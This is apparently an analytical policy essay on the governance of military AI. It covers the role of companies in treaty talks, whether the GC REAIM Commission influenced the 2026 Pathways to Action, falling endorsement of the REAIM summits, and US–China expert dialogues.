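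The programme continued under a different supplier after the protest. Palantir took on the work Google had given up, according to *What Palantir CEO's manifesto tells us* (2026), and the Pentagon later asked Congress for a further $2.3 billion to expand the resulting Maven Smart System. Klare reports that American forces used the system to help identify targets in Iran in 2026. Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, and a government that had relied on the pledge when writing rules would have had no remedy.

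In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting the same limits, while OpenAI made its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar protections. The industry had no single position for a trade association to present. A company may also hesitate to criticise military policy in front of a government that can cancel its contracts.

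Engineers who have left their companies can speak more freely. Liz O'Sullivan, who resigned from the AI company Clarifai over its contribution to Maven, called for a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, in Stop Killer Robots' *Inaction by states allows tech companies and a handful of governments*. But former employees' knowledge goes out of date, and confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say. Organizers who want the views of technical staff should invite some of them individually, even if their employer sends a delegation.

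### Chemical weapons and tobacco

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, completed in 1992, worked closely with industry. Many ordinary products require chemicals that can also be used in weapons, so inspectors would need access to private plants, and manufacturers feared for their trade secrets. Negotiators consulted industry associations, and governments held trial inspections at working factories to find out what inspectors could check without exposing a company's processes. The treaty contains detailed rules on confidentiality. The main American manufacturers' association later urged the US Senate to ratify it.

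This was easier because governments already intended to ban the weapons, so the companies were advising on how to check compliance. The companies also earned their money from other products. In 1990 two American suppliers refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve gas. An AI company with a large civilian business may be in a similar position, but a company that mainly sells targeting software would lose its market if states banned such software.

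Governments took the opposite approach in the World Health Organization's tobacco control convention of 2003. Article 5.3 obliges them to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines from 2008 describe a fundamental conflict between that industry and public health. They advise officials to meet companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and to hold any meetings openly. However, the WHO had invited tobacco companies to give evidence at public hearings in 2000, before governments began negotiating.

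The tobacco model suits those who want to end military AI altogether. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, the parent organisation of Reaching Critical Will, takes this position in its submission to the UN, which describes governance as "insufficient in the face of the profits and power" that developers seek. But most governments in these talks want to use military AI lawfully, and many are the industry's customers, so they cannot treat every supplier as an opponent of their policy. Strict exclusion can also shut out other people. In 2014 the parties to the tobacco convention closed their Moscow conference to the public to keep industry representatives out, and journalists had to leave too.

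The two treaties suggest that companies' role should depend on what states are deciding. States should consult companies about how to test a system or verify a rule, much as the chemical weapons negotiators did. But they should keep companies at the kind of distance the tobacco convention requires when deciding whether to permit a system at all.

### Conditions for a seat

| Condition | Cost | Sign of failure |
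|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose their military AI contracts, current bids and funding of other participants | They lose some commercial privacy; secret contracts appear only in outline | Journalists find a major contract missing from a company's declaration |
| Companies advise on facts, and governments alone draft | Drafters may misunderstand a technical point and have to ask again | A company's preferred wording appears in the text and no state can explain why |
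| The forum publishes companies' submissions | Companies may say less about their own products' faults | Submissions read like brochures, or officials rely on advice that nobody else can find |
| The host allows no sales exhibition | Officials lose live demonstrations; the host may lose sponsors | The pitches move to receptions and side events |
| Independent engineers and company staff have places of their own | The host must pay for travel and protect speakers from retaliation | Every technical speaker works for a supplier or takes its money |

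Disclosure will be the hardest condition to enforce because some contracts are secret. A partial solution is the NYU Stern Center's proposal that Palantir publish its high-risk contracts, impact assessments and safeguards, with exceptions for trade secrets and national security. A forum might require companies to disclose at least the customer, the system's general purpose and the contract's rough value. A company that cannot disclose even this could still answer written questions, but it should not speak in debates on the kind of system it sells.

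Publishing submissions is easier, because the UN's disarmament office already posts the views that outside organisations send in, including the League's. Companies will need some privacy to report failures, so a forum could let a small technical panel hear those accounts in confidence and publish the lessons without names. Any request to change a rule's wording should still be public.

A host can keep product demonstrations without holding a trade fair. In UNIDIR's tabletop exercise, participants considered what a buyer should demand of a system and what to do when it failed. A host could run a similar session with a real product, decide for itself how to test it, and invite independent engineers to question the supplier.

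States could also misuse these conditions, as Russia has used the CCW's rules of procedure against observers. The host should set the conditions before the first meeting, apply them equally to every company, and have a secretariat rule on breaches, so that no single state can use them to exclude a company or a critic.

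## How to tell whether outside advice changed an agreement

Outsiders who speak at a summit and comment on its drafts may still have no effect on what governments agree. Their own accounts are a poor guide, since an institute that has spent two years advising diplomats wants a result to show for it. It is more reliable to follow one recommendation at a time, from its author to the agreed text and then to what armies do:

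1. Write down the recommendation in its author's words, with the date, and find out who paid for the work and who saw it in draft.
2. Look for the same idea in earlier agreements and in other people's proposals.
3. Compare successive drafts of the agreement, and ask negotiators who proposed each change.
4. Check the verb. Governments that "take note of" an idea have promised less than governments that "commit to" it.
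5. Look for a change in a government's rules, training or purchasing that it had not already made or planned.

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) is a good test case because its job was to advise on the subject of the REAIM summits, and it published its recommendations less than five months before the summit in A Coruña.

### Who was behind the Global Commission

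The Dutch government announced the Commission at the 2023 summit. According to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), it was to clarify how to define military AI and how to develop and use it responsibly, and to set out the conditions for governing it. Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Nehal Bhuta joins the Netherlands' Global Commission on Responsible AI* (2024) shows that the Dutch foreign ministry itself invited at least one of the members. The ministry also asked The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute, to act as secretariat, and HCSS lists three of its staff in that role. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired a group of 17 commissioners, most of them academics. Another 31 experts advised them.

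The Commission's final report, *Responsible by Design* (GC REAIM, 2025), names the British foreign office, the Brookings Institution and several universities and think tanks among those that took part in or supported its activities. Yun also thanks the Dutch and South Korean governments for their support. The list gives no amounts, so it is hard to tell how much the Commission depended on any one government.

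Ministries from six countries that have hosted or co-hosted a REAIM summit (Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom) commented on the report during two rounds of review in 2025. The commissioners describe the conclusions as their independent judgement, and that may well be right. But if a later summit text agrees with the report, that may be due as much to the governments' influence on the Commission as to its influence on them.

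Some people also had more than one role. Michael Horowitz, who helped draft the report, had worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon until 2024. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR belonged to the Commission's expert group and also advised on the A Coruña process, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). An idea she favoured could have reached the summit with or without the Commission.

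### Five recommendations and the Pathways to Action

The table sets the Commission's five core recommendations beside the summit texts that came before and after them.

| Commission, September 2025 | The Hague 2023 and Seoul 2024 | Pathways to Action, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base military AI on ethical principles and international law | Both texts require compliance with international law; Seoul adds that AI should be "ethical and human-centric" | Compliance with international law; a "responsible by design" approach |
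| Agree, at a legally binding level, that humans keep control of decisions to authorise nuclear weapons | Seoul has a non-binding clause on human control | No mention of nuclear weapons |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, with training and rigorous testing | Both texts call for national frameworks, human responsibility and training; Seoul adds testing protocols | The same aims in more detail, including audit trails and a national focal point |
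| Set up a permanent dialogue of states, industry and civil society, starting from a yearly REAIM meeting | Promises to continue the dialogue | A request to "upcoming REAIM hosts" to build links with industry; no permanent body |
| Build a central network of experts to help states | Promises of cooperation on training and skills | Regional centres, knowledge-sharing hubs and contact directories; no central network |

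Harjani and Liu made a similar comparison in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. They found that two of the five recommendations, on law and ethics and on national policies, appeared in the Pathways. This count is fair, although the knowledge-sharing hubs in the Pathways come close to part of the proposed network.

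However, governments had accepted the substance of both recommendations before the Commission made them. At the 2023 summit where the Dutch government announced the Commission, endorsers of the REAIM Call to Action promised to work to keep humans "responsible and accountable" and invited states to develop national frameworks and hold training courses. The Seoul Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) added national legislation, legal reviews and testing protocols. The Commission therefore did not introduce these ideas, though it may have helped to keep them in the 2026 text or make them more precise.

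Adopting the recommendation on nuclear weapons would have been a real change, and its omission needs the most explanation. Harjani and Liu find the omission unsurprising because states with nuclear weapons do not want conditions on how they deploy them. They cite General Assembly resolution 80/23, on AI and nuclear weapons, which passed in 2025 by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

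This explains why there was no binding agreement, but not why the Pathways have no clause on the subject. France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States had all endorsed the Seoul text, which called human control over nuclear decisions "especially crucial". The drafters in A Coruña may have wanted to concentrate on practical steps for conventional forces, or some government may no longer have wanted the clause, but it is impossible to tell without the drafts.

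The Commission recommended agreement "at a legally binding level", but its explanation below the recommendation would accept national policy declarations, which would not normally bind a state towards others. A UN disarmament official who welcomed the report highlighted the call for a legally binding instrument (UNODA, 2025). Anyone tracing the recommendation therefore has to decide whether to look only for a binding agreement or to count national declarations too.

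States probably dropped the permanent dialogue and the expert network because of the cost. Harjani and Liu suggest that governments are wary of creating new bodies they would have to keep funding. A yearly meeting would also have required future hosts before any had volunteered. Kenya has agreed to host the next summit, so the dialogue is still continuing, but it will last only as long as some government offers to pay for it.

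### Why a matching phrase is weak evidence

The Commission's best claim to influence is the phrase "responsible by design", meaning that developers build in legal and ethical safeguards from the start. The phrase appears in the Pathways but in neither earlier summit text. In a separate paragraph of the Pathways, governments also "take note of" the Commission's report and single out its emphasis on responsibility by design, risk-based governance and oversight.

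HCSS (2026) says this reference demonstrates the Commission's "direct contribution to advancing policy action". The reference shows that the drafters knew the report and chose to mention it. But the UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval, and diplomats generally use the phrase that way. The ideas that governments singled out also include none of the three recommendations they left out.

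The phrase had other possible sources. Engineers and philosophers have written for years about designing values into technology, and the Commission's report cites another organisation's "Lawful by Design" project. Even if the words did come from the Commission, governments may have adopted them as a new name for something they already intended to do.

The Pathways recommend audit trails, which record how an army used a system. But Palantir's Alex Karp and Stop Killer Robots had both raised traceability in 2023, and the Seoul text had called for more work on it. Palantir, Stop Killer Robots and the Commission could each cite this recommendation as proof of their own success.

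The Red Cross has a stronger case that its advice changed the text in the CCW talks, where extra wording followed its suggestion about the word "lethal". The chair also circulated successive drafts, so observers could see when the wording changed. REAIM includes more outsiders, but no comparable series of drafts appears to be public for the Pathways, so it is harder to check whether outsiders changed the text.

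Tracing an idea into what states do requires the same care. The Pathways encourage governments to name a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. If a ministry that endorsed the text appoints one in 2027 and cites the Pathways as its reason, that would be good evidence that the text had an effect. The British defence ministry's senior posts for responsible AI would not be evidence, because they already existed by the end of 2024. Even a new appointment would not show who had suggested the idea to the drafters, so that would still need to be traced.

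### How many states signed

An agreement also needs government support to influence practice, and support for REAIM has fallen. Each count of supporting states needs a date because states keep joining after a summit ends.

| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States present | 80 at the ministers' roundtable | 96 | about 85 |
| Endorsers at the close | 57 | 61 | 35 |
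| Later counts | 58 (September 2025) | 63 (September 2025) | 40 (26 February 2026); 45 (undated Spanish list) |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |

When each summit closed, endorsers made up about 71 per cent of the states present in The Hague, 64 per cent in Seoul and 41 per cent in A Coruña. These shares are rough because organisers counted attendance in different ways. On the later Spanish list, the share for A Coruña is about 53 per cent, so the share of endorsers still fell, but by less than the first reports suggested. The closing figures for Seoul come from Ji (2024), *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use*, and the later figures for the first two summits come from GC REAIM.

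American policy is the most common explanation. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the Trump administration had unsettled American allies, who hesitated to sign principles that the United States might oppose. They also note that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul. Several delegates gave Waldersee a similar account of the tensions between the United States and Europe.

The lists of endorsers partly support this. Poland, Slovakia and the three Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection, are on the Dutch government's 2023 list but not on the list Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published for 2026. But seven of the eight Arab endorsers from 2023 are also missing, and a quarrel between Washington and Europe is a less obvious reason for them to stay out. Some may have left before 2026, as China did. The Spanish list also includes twelve countries that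 were not on the 2023 list, among them Austria, Kenya, Pakistan and Ukraine.

Another explanation is that the text had become more specific. Afina told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even though these were not binding. Governments can more easily agree that humans should remain responsible than accept audit trails that might show humans were not responsible. But the Seoul text was already more practical than the one from The Hague, and it had more endorsers.

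Harjani and Liu put more weight on delay. Spain had originally planned the summit for the second half of 2025, and they think some of the momentum disappeared before it took place. This is hard to test because relations with Washington were worsening over the same months. They reject the idea that the parallel UN process drew states away from REAIM, since REAIM's founders sponsored the UN resolutions to take its ideas to more countries. A government could still have decided that a UN vote was enough. But the large majority for the December 2025 resolution at least shows that most states had not lost interest in the subject.

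The change in American policy probably explains most of the sudden drop, and the more demanding text made it easier for hesitant governments to stay out. Both the policy and the text changed between Seoul and A Coruña, so it is impossible to tell from the totals how much each contributed.

The totals are even weaker evidence of outsiders' influence. Ji reports that 1,952 people took part in Seoul, but this figure counts officials and outsiders together and does not show who influenced the text. All three summits invited outsiders, so their presence is unlikely to explain why support rose slightly and then fell sharply. Good outside advice could even reduce the number of endorsers, by making a text so precise that some governments refuse to endorse it.

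### Private talks between American and Chinese experts

Neither China nor the United States endorsed the Pathways, so a forum like REAIM may not be the best way to influence either country. A less public alternative is a Track II dialogue, in which experts from different countries meet unofficially and often report the results to their governments.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. John Allen, a retired Marine general who then led Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, were its leading figures. Participants met in private, and a joint working group compared what technical terms meant to each side. In 2020 Allen and Fu published essays on how their countries could reduce the risks of military AI, and in 2024 the two institutions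 released a glossary of AI terms. A glossary can help because negotiators who use "human control" in different senses can think they agree when they don't.

The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged another set of meetings in Geneva in 2023. Staff from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts, including some from Tsinghua, and officials in Washington and Beijing knew about it. The talks were more about the safety of advanced AI in general than about weapons. They became public only when the Financial Times reported them in January 2024, and the participants issued no joint report that others could compare with later policy.

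In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue may have helped, as it had brought together well-connected people from both countries for five years, but neither government publicly credited it. The United States had already made the same commitment with France and Britain in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. American and Chinese officials had also held their own talks on AI in May 2024.

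Two months before the Biden–Xi statement, China declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint, which also called for human control over nuclear weapons. The Blueprint was broader than the statement. It covered actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use them as well as the decision itself, which could include the systems that warn of an attack. It also contained 19 other clauses. China may have preferred the statement's narrower wording, the private setting or the chance to deal with Washington as an equal. Any of these would be a reason to keep a bilateral channel open alongside the summits.

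Access to officials does not guarantee that experts will discuss the right subject. The five recognised nuclear powers sponsor a dialogue, begun in 2009, in which experts and young scholars discuss nuclear risks. As of February 2025, it did not cover the link between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology.

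Privacy helps experts test ideas, but it also prevents anyone else from checking their influence. Other countries do not take part, even if a war between the two powers would affect them, and neither do campaigners who speak for civilians. Former officials may repeat their governments' positions or mistake a polite hearing for agreement. Organisers do not have to announce every meeting, so outsiders cannot easily tell how active either dialogue was in 2026.

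In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement covers more than nuclear weapons, but "involve" is weaker than "control". The report appeared on the Friday of the CCW Review Conference, where American diplomats were resisting negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. No public evidence connects the agreement to a Track II dialogue. Participants in such dialogues who want credit for a later agreement could deposit their recommendations with a neutral archive before the leaders meet and publish them, with the original date, a few years afterwards.
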